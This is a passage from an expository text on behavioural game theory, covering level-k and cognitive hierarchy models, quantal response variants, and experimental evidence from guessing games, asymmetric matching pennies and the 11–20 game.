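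In these models, players above level 0 understand the game and want the money. They choose the best option given their beliefs, and their only shortcut is a simple model of other people. Even a player who could work out the whole equilibrium may doubt that others will.

Level-k players choose definite actions, and Crawford and colleagues report that the mix of levels is fairly stable in most applications. The model can therefore predict in which games play will depart from equilibrium, and in which direction. This addresses some economists' fear that a theory without Nash equilibrium could predict anything.

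John Maynard Keynes described this kind of thinking in 1936, when he compared professional investment to a newspaper contest. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A clever reader would work out what average opinion expected average opinion to be, rather than pick their own favourites or the faces that most people found prettiest. Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Economists often call the guessing game a beauty contest because of this comparison.

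### How each level forms its beliefs

A level-0 player does not reason about others and, in the usual version, chooses every action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, and in general a level-k player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level k − 1. Each level above 0 depends only on the choices of the level below it, so the reasoning is not circular.

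Level 0 may describe hardly anyone. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) note in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games* that researchers usually treat it as a player's idea of others, not as an actual player. It still matters a great deal because every higher level builds on it. Researchers disagree about what level 0 should do in some games.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed the beliefs. In their model, players know that the others are a mixture of levels, but they imagine nobody at their own level or above. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that their share is

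$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k, \qquad g_k(h) = 0 \quad \text{for } h \ge k$$

The player considers only levels below their own and scales up the true shares of those levels to total 100%. A level-1 player still expects only level 0, while a level-2 player expects levels 0 and 1 in their true ratio. Camerer and colleagues justify excluding the other levels by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their skill relative to others.

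The shares could each be a separate parameter, but Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, which has only one:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here τ is the mean number of steps that people take. The share of level k is τ/k times the share of level k − 1, so this ratio falls as k rises, which makes sense if each step adds to the load on memory. With τ = 1.5, 22% of people are level 0, 33% are level 1, 25% are level 2, 13% are level 3 and 7% are higher. Estimating a separate share for every level up to 7, instead of deriving the shares from τ, improved the log likelihood by less than 1% in four of five data sets.

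Level-k and cognitive hierarchy players behave identically at levels 0 and 1, and can differ from level 2 upwards. Level-k beliefs get less realistic as k rises. For example, a level-6 player believes that everyone else is level 5, though hardly anyone is. Cognitive hierarchy beliefs get more accurate as k rises, because the cut-off at the player's own level excludes fewer people. In this model, players at very high levels have almost the same beliefs and make the same choices, so they gain nothing by thinking further.

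### The guessing game, level by level

In the guessing game, players choose numbers between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Suppose the group is large enough that players can ignore the effect of their own guess. Level 0 guesses at random, so its average guess is 50. Level 1 guesses two-thirds of that, 33.3, and each higher level guesses two-thirds of what the level below it guesses. If the target is a fraction p of the average, level k guesses 50 × p^k.

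With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model believes that 40% of the other players are level 0 and 60% are level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the best guess is 26.7.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
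| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses continue down towards 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off just above 22. The winning number in this population, whose average guess is 33.5, is also just above 22.

In the first round of Nagel's experiment, where the target was two-thirds of the average guess, 66 German students in groups of about 15 guessed 37.2 on average, and nobody guessed 0. In a version where the target was half the average, 48 people guessed 26.7 on average. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, point out that the guesses bunched near 50 × p^k for k = 1, 2 and 3, where p is the target fraction, and that the bunches moved when the target changed. These points are 33, 22 and 15 for two-thirds, and 25, 12.5 and 6 for one-half. Noise around an equilibrium would be unlikely to produce several peaks or to move them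 this way.

The match is not exact, since the most common guess in the two-thirds game was 25. Nagel's data also fit another kind of reasoning. Some players might rule out guesses above 66.7, treat the remaining ones as equally likely, and choose two-thirds of their average. That average is 33.3, so they would guess 22.2, the same as level 2.

Camerer and colleagues collected first guesses from many groups and estimated the τ whose predicted average was closest to each group's actual average. The groups below all had a target of two-thirds or 0.7 of the average.

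| Group | People | Average guess | Most common guess | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 33 | 1.0 |
| German students (Nagel) | 66 | 37.2 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 27 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 0 | 3.7 |

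Because the researchers chose each τ to match the average guess, the match is no evidence for the model. The spread of guesses is a better test. Across all 24 groups, the correlation between predicted and actual standard deviations was 0.72. The model does worse for the newspaper readers and the game theorists. With τ at 3.0, it predicts that the most common guess among newspaper readers will be 24, but it was 1. Evidently many readers knew or worked out the equilibrium while many others were far from it, so an average of three steps of reasoning describes neither group.

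These newspaper readers entered three contests of between about 1,500 and 3,700 people. They chose to take part, so they were probably keener on puzzles than most. In *One, two, (three), infinity*, Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002) studied newspaper and laboratory contests and used participants' explanations of their guesses to work out their levels. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, its average guess moves close to 0, so all these figures describe initial play only.

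### Solving the lopsided matching pennies game

Row should choose Top if the chance that Column plays Left is above 12.5%, the Nash probability, and Column should choose Right if the chance that Row plays Top is above 50%. Level 0 players choose each option half the time in both roles, and the choices of the higher levels can be worked out from there, one level at a time.

1. A level-1 Row player expects Left half the time. Top is then worth 180 cents and Bottom 60, so this player chooses Top. A level-1 Column player expects Top half the time, which makes both Left and Right worth 60. Camerer and colleagues assume that players who are indifferent split evenly, so half of level-1 Column players choose Left.
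2. A level-2 Row player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1 in the Column role. Both split evenly, so the player again expects Left half the time and chooses Top. A level-2 Column player expects level 0 and level 1 in the Row role in the proportion 40 to 60. The expected chance of Top is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 80%, which makes Right worth 72 cents and Left 48. This player chooses Right.
3. A level-3 Row player adds the level-2 Column players, who all choose Right, and so expects Left 34% of the time. That is still well above 12.5%, so this player chooses Top. A level-3 Column player expects Top 86% of the time and chooses Right.
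4. For higher levels, the expected chance of Left falls towards 28% and the expected chance of Top rises towards 89%. Neither crosses its threshold, so every further Row player chooses Top and every further Column player chooses Right.

In the Row role, everyone except half of level 0 therefore chooses Top. Level 0 is 22.3% of the population, so the model predicts Top 100 − 11.2 = 89% of the time. In the Column role, half of level 0 and half of level 1 choose Left. These two levels are 55.8% of the population, so the model predicts Left 28% of the time.

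The same steps give predictions for the other two versions of the game, which differ only in Row's payoff at Top-Left.

| Row's payoff in Top-Left | Top: Nash | Top: hierarchy | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: hierarchy | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 89% | 96% | 12.5% | 28% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 11% | 8% | 91% | 72% | 80% |

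The model gets the own-payoff effect right in both directions, with a τ taken from other games. In the 320 version, it makes the 50 observed choices about 93,000 times as likely as Nash equilibrium does, and nearly twice as likely as the QRE does with λ fitted to those same choices. The gain over Nash comes entirely from Row's choices, since Column's are about 2.3 times as likely under Nash as under the cognitive hierarchy.

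The overestimate of Left comes mostly from the level-1 Column players, who are a third of the population and choose Left or Right with equal probability. If they all chose Right, Left would drop to 11%. But with only 25 Column players, the gap may also be chance. If each played Left with probability 0.28, four or fewer would play Left in about one sample in eight. The best-fitting τ for this version alone is about 2.4, which gives 95% Top and 15% Left, almost exactly what people did. For the version with 44 cents, the best-fitting τ is about 2.

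In the level-k model, Row's choice keeps switching between Top and Bottom as the level rises. A level-3 Row player expects only level-2 Column players, who choose Right, and so switches to Bottom. A level-4 Column player expects Bottom and switches to Left, so a level-5 Row player chooses Top again. The overall prediction depends on the share of players at each level. If half were level 1 and half level 2, Row would always choose Top and Column would choose Left 25% of the time.

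In both models, almost nobody deliberately randomises. Choices vary because people reason to different depths, and to an observer this can look much like a population playing mixed strategies.

### Sixteen games per person

Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed an experiment to tell different ways of reasoning apart. A single guess of 22 can come from level-2 reasoning, from ruling out guesses that could never be best, or from a hunch, so they had each person play 16 two-person guessing games in which each way of reasoning produces a different sequence of guesses.

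Each player had a lower limit of 100 or 300 and an upper limit of 500 or 900 on their guess, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. Players earned more the closer their guess came to their target multiplied by their partner's guess. They had a new partner in each game and got no feedback until the end. The limits and targets were hidden in boxes on the screen, and the computer recorded which boxes each player opened and in what order.

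For example, a player may have limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3, while their partner has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7.

- Level 1 expects the partner to guess 600 on average, the middle of the partner's range, and guesses 1.3 × 600 = 780.
- Level 2 expects a level-1 partner, who would guess 0.7 × 500 = 350, and guesses 1.3 × 350 = 455.
- Level 3 expects a level-2 partner, who would guess 0.7 × 780 = 546, and guesses about 710.
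- In equilibrium the player guesses 390. The two targets multiply to 0.91, which is below 1, so best replies to best replies keep shrinking until the partner reaches the lower limit of 300, and 1.3 × 300 = 390.

Of the 88 people in the main treatments, 43 guessed exactly what one of these rules implies in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty matched level 1, twelve matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so such matches are very unlikely to be luck. Nobody matched the rule of deleting dominated guesses and treating the rest as equally likely, which can be told apart from level 2 because the two rules imply different guesses in 13 of the 16 games.

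The level-k rules assume that players care only about their own money and understand the payoffs. The choices of 35 people matched levels 1 to 3 to the exact number, so spite, generosity, confusion and dislike of risk are poor explanations of why they missed the equilibrium.

The other 45 people were harder to classify. Most were not guessing blindly, since only 14 of them broke simple dominance in 20% or more of the games, while random guesses would break it in 38%. Records of which boxes they opened helped classify some of them. A level-1 player needs only the partner's limits and the player's own target. A level-2 player must also look up the partner's target and the player's own limits, because the partner's reasoning depends on them. An equilibrium player has to compare the two targets. Searches alone showed which rule a few people followed, but most searches were less clear. By combining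 searches with guesses, Costa-Gomes and Crawford could reliably classify 55 of the 88 people, of whom ten followed equilibrium and nearly all the rest followed level 1 or level 2. They also tested for a common rule they might have left out and found no sign of one.

The eight apparent equilibrium players may not have fully reasoned about equilibrium. They made equilibrium guesses less often when one target was above 1 and the other below, and whenever they departed from equilibrium in games where level 3 gives a different answer, they moved towards the level-3 guess. In a separate treatment, the experimenters taught people a rule and had them play against a computer that followed a known strategy. A large majority could then find the right guesses, including the equilibrium ones, but equilibrium was much harder than the level-k rules. Most untrained people who missed the equilibrium were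 therefore capable of finding it.

The experimenters recruited from quantitative courses and dismissed about a fifth of the recruits, mostly for failing a test on the game's rules, so the general population may contain more people who follow no decision rule at all. Crawford argues that the results conflict with the Poisson distribution, under which the shares of levels 1, 2 and 3 would imply far more level-0 players than the researchers found.

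### Why low levels sometimes choose the Nash action

Level 1 never picks a dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the partner does. Level 2 expects a partner who avoids dominated actions, so its choice survives a second round of deleting them. In two-person games, a level-k player's choice survives k rounds. If a game takes only two rounds to solve, level 2 and above choose the Nash action, although they don't reason about equilibrium. If it takes 18 rounds, levels 1 to 3 can choose actions far from the Nash action.

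Both kinds of game were among Costa-Gomes and Crawford's sixteen. In one, a player with limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 1.5 faced a partner who could guess no lower than 300, so the ideal guess was at least 450. Levels 1, 2 and 3 all chose the equilibrium of 500, as did 69% of the subjects. The game worked out above, where the three levels guess 780, 455 and 710, takes 18 rounds to reach the equilibrium of 390. Only one of 88 subjects guessed it.

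In some games, Nash equilibrium predicts one player's choices better than the other's. In a game that Camerer and colleagues take from an earlier experiment, one of Row's four actions is best whatever Column does, and 92% of Row players chose it. Column's best reply is Left, but 36% of Column players chose Right. Level-1 Column players choose Right because it pays more against a Row player who chooses at random, while higher-level players foresee Row's choice and choose Left. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 82% of Row players choose the best action and 45% of Column players choose Right, compared with 100% and 0% in Nash equilibrium.

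A two-person version of the ordinary guessing game is a harder test for the model. With two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the lower guess always wins, so no guess does better than 0 against any opponent. The model therefore predicts that everyone from level 1 upwards will choose 0, as Nash equilibrium does. Yet 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54.2 on average, and the model fits their guesses best with τ = 0, which means that all of them guessed at random. At the nearby California Institute of Technology, 24 students averaged 21.7, and their most common guess was 0. The model assumes that level-1 players recognize that the lower guess wins, but many people apparently do not.

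### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) uses a game meant to make step-by-step reasoning as easy as possible. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, so level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Level 1 would also ask for 19 if level 0 chose at random.

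The game has no equilibrium in which players choose with certainty. A request of 20 earns 20 for sure, so in a mixed equilibrium every other request in use must also earn 20 on average. For a request of 19, this means the other player must ask for 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. By the same reasoning, the probability of 19 must be 10%, that of 18 must be 15%, and so on. The equilibrium is the same in a second version, which Arad and Rubinstein designed to make 20 more attractive by also giving the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11.

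| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, both versions | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Basic version, 108 students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Second version, 72 students | 3% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 47% | 13% |

In the basic version, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. The experimenters then asked them, without warning, to explain their choice. Almost all of those who chose 17 to 19 described level-k reasoning. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one person described four steps. Given the other students' choices, 17 earned the most, 23 shekels on average, compared with 22.4 for 16 and just over 20 for 18 and 19. The 42% who asked for 18 or 19 would have earned more by thinking one or two steps further, but a fourth step would have earned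 them less than three.

A third version removed the certain loss of a shekel at each step, which might have explained why players stopped, by guaranteeing the same 17 shekels for every request below 20. Of 53 students, 70% still chose 17, 18 or 19. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people stop because they do not believe others will go beyond two steps. They connect this to a finding from psychology that most people cannot follow a sentence with four nested thoughts, as a full statement of level-4 reasoning would have.

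Reasoning in fiction seems to have a similar limit. In M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, an adviser tells a fugitive to ride north towards the cold mountains, because his pursuers will expect him to go south, where the weather is milder. Crawford classifies this as level-3 reasoning, and in 2008 he offered $100 for the first clearly explained example of level 4 or higher in fiction.

Players' choices in the 11–20 game were less tidy than their explanations suggest. The best-fitting model, with levels 0 to 3, still attributes about a third of choices to random error. The explanations also did not support the cognitive hierarchy, in which players consider several lower levels, though people may not mention a small group they expect to ask for 20. The τ that fits the basic version is 2.36. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*,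 found the same shallow reasoning and little learning when people repeated the game. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence, because hurried people were less drawn to high numbers.

Level-k reasoning may be less common elsewhere than in games that encourage it. In Shapiro and colleagues' experiment, players received two signals about an unknown quantity and earned more for matching both that quantity and a multiple of the other players' average. Many people followed level-k predictions when both signals were public and matching the others had a large effect on earnings. When one signal was private, very few did, and those who started out following the predictions often stopped.

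### Estimates of τ

Across their 24 groups of guessing-game players, Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.3 and a mean of 1.6. They then fitted the model to games played without feedback: 33 matrix games, 22 games with mixed equilibria, and an entry game in which 12 people decide at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room. The median estimate for individual games was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. When they fitted one τ to each data set, the estimates ranged from 0.73 for the entry game to 1.73.

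They recommend τ = 1.5 as a general-purpose value, which would leave the model with no parameter to estimate. As a check, they predicted each of five data sets with τ fitted on the other four. The squared error was between 16% and 56% of Nash equilibrium's in the four sets of matrix and mixed games, but 94% in the entry game, where Nash was already accurate.

They also asked how much more a player would have earned by best responding to a model's predictions than the subjects earned on average. The most a player could have gained was by best responding to the actual frequencies of choices. Using the cognitive hierarchy model, again with τ from the other data sets, would have achieved between 17% and 71% of this gain. Using Nash equilibrium would have achieved at most 39%, and in the mixed games a player who used it would have earned less than the subjects did on average.

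In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, however, many people chose the Nash action although no number of steps in the hierarchy leads to it. The model fits these games best when τ is zero, so that everyone chooses at random and at least a third of them pick that action. Including these games pulls the common estimate of τ for the whole data set to zero, and Camerer and colleagues left them out when they computed it.

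## Models that combine noise with limited reasoning

Level-k models can't explain some of Stahl and Wilson's games, in which many people chose an action that no number of reasoning steps leads to. Quantal response equilibrium can't explain the lopsided matching pennies game, because it assumes correct beliefs and Row players misjudged Column. One response is that both families are partly right. People make errors, less often when the errors would lose them more, and they also reason only a few steps. Neither fact implies the other, since a person can reason one step ahead without error, or many steps ahead with errors at each step.

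Wright and Leyton-Brown favor combining noise with limited reasoning, partly because the noise models predicted better on some of their data sets and the level models on others. They think step-by-step reasoning is an actual mental process. They are less sure about the noise models' assumption that people make an error less often when it would lose them more payoff, which they think may only be a convenient approximation.

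### Quantal level-k

Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, combined the two ideas before QRE had appeared in print. Write Q(s; λ) for the logit choice probabilities of a player with precision λ who expects the other player to follow the mixed strategy s. In the quantal level-k model, as Wright and Leyton-Brown define it, there are three levels:

- Level 0 chooses at random, which gives the strategy s₀.
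- Level 1 plays s₁ = Q(s₀; λ₁).
- Level 2 plays s₂ = Q(ŝ₁; λ₂), where ŝ₁ = Q(s₀; λ̂₁) is its forecast of level 1.

Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors, but they can misjudge how often, because λ̂₁ need not equal λ₁. The model's five parameters are the three precisions and the shares of levels 1 and 2.

A low λ̂₁ can also have the same effect as a belief that some opponents are level-0. In the matching pennies game, a level-2 Column player in the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 expects Top 80% of the time. A quantal level-2 player with λ̂₁ = 0.0116 expects the same without assuming that there are any level-0 players. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the model to their ten data sets, λ₁ was 0.16 but λ̂₁ was only 0.05. They suspected that the model was approximating a hierarchy in which level-2 players take both lower levels into account.

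### Quantal cognitive hierarchy

The quantal cognitive hierarchy builds that suspicion into the model. A level-k player has the usual cognitive hierarchy beliefs g_k(h) but responds to them by the logit rule:

$$s_k = Q\left(\sum_{h<k} g_k(h)\, s_h;\ \lambda\right)$$

In the Poisson version, the model has two parameters, τ and λ. Players know λ and allow for each other's errors.

With τ = 1.5 and λ = 0.05, the matching pennies game works out as follows.

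| Level | Share of players | Top, exact | Top, quantal | Left, exact | Left, quantal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 99.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 13% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 19% |
| 4 and above | 7% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 89% | 88% | 28% | 37% |

Row players expect to gain at least 80 cents from Top, so noise hardly affects them. Column players at level 2 and above expect to gain only 24 to 31 cents from Right, so with noise about a fifth of them choose Left. This moves the prediction for Left away from the 16% that Goeree and Holt observed, and the 50 choices in their data are about six times as likely under the exact hierarchy as under the noisy one. With τ at 1.5, no other finite λ would do better than the exact hierarchy, because any noise raises the predicted share of Left and lowers that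 of Top.

Adding noise worsens the predictions more in the version where Top-Left pays Row 44 cents. Against a random opponent, Bottom is worth only 18 cents more than Top, so 29% of level-1 Row players choose Top by mistake. The quantal model predicts 34% Top and 56% Left, compared with 11% and 72% in the exact hierarchy and 8% and 80% in the data. A larger λ brings the predictions closer to the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend starting values of λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12, which give 19% Top and 65% Left.

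Both versions assume that level 0 chooses at random. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) let level 0 lean towards actions with, for example, the highest possible payoff, the best worst case or the largest joint payoff. A level-0 Row player drawn to the 320 cents would choose Top more than half the time. Level-1 Column players would then prefer Right instead of being indifferent, which would correct the main reason the models predict Left too often.

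### Noisy introspection

A hierarchy stops the reasoning at a fixed depth. Goeree and Holt's *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004) lets it fade out. A player chooses with precision λ, given a belief about the other player. That belief is itself a logit response with the lower precision λ/t, where t is above 1, to a belief about a belief, which has precision λ/t², and so on:

$$s = Q\big(Q\big(Q(\dots;\ \lambda/t^2);\ \lambda/t\big);\ \lambda\big)$$

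Far enough down the chain of reasoning, precision is so low that play is practically random, whatever the player assumes at that step. The model therefore makes a unique prediction, even in games with several Nash equilibria. As t grows, the prediction approaches quantal level-1 play, which is a logit response to random play. If t is 1 and the chain converges, its limit is a QRE.

With λ = 0.05 and t = 2, Row imagines a Column player with a precision of 0.025, who in turn imagines a Row player with a precision of 0.0125. Row then expects Left 35% of the time and chooses Top 97% of the time, while Column expects Top 93% of the time and chooses Left 15% of the time. In the experiment, people chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16% of the time. Row overestimates Left in the model because Row underestimates Column's precision, and the data suggest that real Row players overestimated Left too.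 The close fit is partly luck, though, because the same values of λ and t give 30% Top and 61% Left in the 44-cent version, far from what people did.

### QRE with players of different precision

*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) extends QRE by giving each player a separate λ. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the distribution of λ in the population but not any particular opponent's λ. Each player makes a logit response to the average behaviour of all types, and beliefs are still correct.

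In truncated QRE, players consider opponents only up to some maximum λ, which is higher for players who are more precise themselves. They know the relative proportions of opponents below that maximum and how a player with any given λ would behave, so their only mistake is to leave out the most precise opponents. Rogers and colleagues justify this mistake as they do the beliefs in the cognitive hierarchy, by overconfidence and the effort of thinking about more types.

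A special case provides the link to the cognitive hierarchy. In it, λ takes only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, the shares of these types follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and players know only about types below their own. Type 0 chooses at random. Type 1 has precision γ and believes that everyone is type 0. Type 2 has precision 2γ and believes in a mixture of types 0 and 1. The result is a quantal cognitive hierarchy in which people who think further also choose more precisely. With τ = 1.5 and γ = 0.05, it predicts 89% Top and 30% Left in the matching pennies game.

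Rogers and colleagues proved that as γ grows without limit, the choice probabilities in this model converge to those of the Poisson cognitive hierarchy with the same τ. Type 1 has the same beliefs in both models, so with a large enough γ it almost always picks the same best response. Type 2 therefore faces almost the same opponents in both models and makes the same choice, and the same reasoning applies to each higher type. Types beyond some point are too rare to affect the limit.

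The theorem holds for almost all finite games. The exceptions are games in which some level is exactly indifferent, such as the lopsided matching pennies game, where level-1 Column players are indifferent. Convergence still happens in that game because the logit rule and the cognitive hierarchy both split indifferent players evenly.

The cognitive hierarchy model is the limit of a quantal response equilibrium in which players underestimate how responsive others are to payoffs. Quantal response and level-k models therefore differ only in their assumptions about how noisy people's own choices are and whether people know how responsive their opponents are.

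### Seventeen matrix games and a betting game

To compare the models, Rogers and colleagues ran four sessions in April 2004 with 74 students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played 17 matrix games once each, with a new random partner each time. Twelve of the games were rescaled versions of Stahl and Wilson's games, which the experimenters chose partly because the cognitive hierarchy model cannot explain the frequent Nash play in some of them. Four others contained identical copies of an action.

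They fitted each model twice, once with separate parameters for every game and once with the same parameters for all 17. The table shows the improvement in log likelihood over random choice. A model that reproduced the observed frequencies would score 274.

| Model | Parameters | Fitted game by game | One fit for all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | τ | 226 | 90 |
| QRE | λ | 195 | 137 |
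| Heterogeneous QRE | mean and spread of λ | 197 | 146 |
| Truncated QRE | τ and γ | 236 | 165 |

The cognitive hierarchy model beat QRE when τ could vary between games, but it came last when τ had to be the same in every game. The estimates of τ for individual games ranged from 0 to 13.9. A small change in τ can make all the players at one level switch actions at once, whereas logit choices change gradually. Letting players differ in precision added little when their beliefs were correct, but much more when they took only less precise players into account.

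In 12 of the 17 games, the fits of QRE and the cognitive hierarchy were less than five points apart. The cognitive hierarchy fit clearly better in four of the other five. One of those four was a version of asymmetric matching pennies in which Row had two copies of Bottom and Column had two copies of Right. The logit rule counts each copy as a separate option, so QRE predicted that Row would choose one of the Bottoms 49% of the time and Column would choose one of the Rights 67% of the time. The actual rates were 22% and 29%. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 27% and 50%, because an identical copy does not attract players who best respond.

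QRE clearly outperformed the cognitive hierarchy model in a game with three actions, A, B and C, where the Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose C. The best response to random play is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B, so further steps of reasoning alternate between A and B and never reach C. But 63% of people chose C. QRE predicted 64%, while the cognitive hierarchy model fit best at τ = 0, where a third of players choose each action.

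The students also played a betting game for 25 rounds. One of four states, A to D, occurred at random. Player 1 learned only whether it was in the pair A–B or C–D, and Player 2 learned whether it was A, in the pair B–C, or D. If both bet, Player 1 received 67, 7, 55 or 19 points in states A, B, C and D respectively, and Player 2 received the rest of a 70-point total. Otherwise, they played another game worth 36 points on average.

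Player 2 loses by betting in A and so shouldn't bet there. Player 1 can then only lose by betting in A–B and shouldn't bet there either. Without those bets, Player 2 can only lose by betting in B–C, and if Player 2 doesn't bet there, Player 1 can only lose by betting in C–D. In equilibrium, the two players therefore never bet against each other. In practice, in A and D, where the right choice is obvious, Player 2 bet 5.5% and 96.7% of the time, respectively. In B–C, Player 2 bet about 45% of the time.

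The cognitive hierarchy fitted the obvious choices well, predicting 2.3% and 97.7%, while QRE was too noisy, predicting 12.9% and 78.7%. But QRE correctly predicts more betting in B–C than in C–D, whereas the hierarchy predicts the opposite at every τ. Truncated QRE got both features roughly right and fitted best, with a log likelihood 27 points higher than QRE's and 49 points higher than the hierarchy's. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment for combining noise with limited reasoning, although practice may have affected choices over the 25 rounds.

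### Deriving both limits from one constraint

The models so far treat noise and shallow reasoning as separate assumptions. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) tries to derive both from a limit on how much information a player can process. It starts from the account in which logit choice balances payoff against the effort of thinking, and measures that effort by how far a player's choice probabilities move from the default probabilities p(a) of someone who does no thinking. The player then chooses action a with probability proportional to p(a)e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the payoff and β is set by the limit on processing. If the defaults are equal, this is the logit rule with precision β.

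In their quantal hierarchy model, Evans and Prokopenko then treat reasoning about others as a sequence of such decisions, with my choice followed by your reply, my reply to that, and so on. The processing budget starts at β and falls to βγᵏ after k steps, where γ lies between 0 and 1 (and is unrelated to the γ of truncated QRE). When the budget is almost gone, the player's forecast is just the default probabilities, and the chain ends. The model therefore needs no separate parameter for the depth of reasoning.

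In their example, a player asks for a percentage of a pie, and a second party earns 100 minus the request by accepting it or 50 by rejecting it. When β is unlimited, a player with γ = 0 ignores the reply and asks for everything, while a player with γ = 1 foresees that any request above 50 will fail and asks for 49. When β is finite, the requests vary randomly. With γ = 1 and equal defaults, the model reduces to a version of QRE for games with successive moves.

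The derivation uses the cost of thinking to explain the logit rule at each step, but it assumes the rate at which the budget shrinks. That rate follows the same pattern as the precisions in noisy introspection, with γ in place of 1/t. The model also describes one typical player, so it does poorly on groups that mix beginners and experts. On data not used for fitting, it ranked first overall among five models, but QRE did better in five of six groups playing the guessing game.

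### The cost of extra parameters

Some of the combined models' better fit may come from their flexibility alone. Truncated QRE includes the cognitive hierarchy as a limit, so it can never do worse on the data used to fit it. An extra parameter with no real effect still adds up to about half a point of log likelihood on average, by fitting chance variation. Seventeen such parameters could account for most of the 10-point gain over the hierarchy when each game is fitted separately. They can't account for the 75-point gain when all the games share one set of parameters, but that gain might still depend on the particular games, some of which the experimenters had picked because the hierarchy fails in them.

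Testing models on games that were not used to fit them shows whether extra parameters improve prediction. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model ranked the same on the fitted and unseen games only 45% of the time. One quantal level-k model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the fitted games and fourteenth on the unseen games. The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model predicted unseen games better than the five-parameter quantal level-k model.

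Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, ran a stricter version of the test. They put the amounts from 11 to 20 in a row of boxes and paid a bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the partner's. With the amounts in increasing order, this is Arad and Rubinstein's game. In another arrangement, the row began with 19, fell to 11 and ended with 20. Level-k reasoning starts at the 20 and moves one box left per step, so the order of the other amounts should not matter. Many people still chose 19, although it was now nine steps away. This makes sense if they expected noisy opponents, because any box then has some chance of winning the bonus, and 19 gives up only one point compared with 20.

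They fitted each model to the original arrangement alone and then used it to predict choices in five other games. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% reproduces the observed frequencies. Noisy introspection, in a two-parameter version with Poisson-distributed levels, scored 81%. QRE, which has one parameter and in which players expect each other to make errors, scored 79%. Four level-k models in which players make errors but don't expect others to scored between 17% and 60%, also with two parameters each.

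## Nash equilibrium as the result of practice

Most of the experiments described so far recorded people's first encounters with a game. Many economists who rely on Nash equilibrium would accept that beginners depart from it, because they think it describes how people play once they have learned from experience what others do. The economist David Levine, in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* (2012), calls Nash equilibrium a setting in which no further learning is possible. Someone with a wrong belief about the other players may discover the mistake and play differently, so play can settle only where beliefs are correct.

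### How learning could lead to equilibrium

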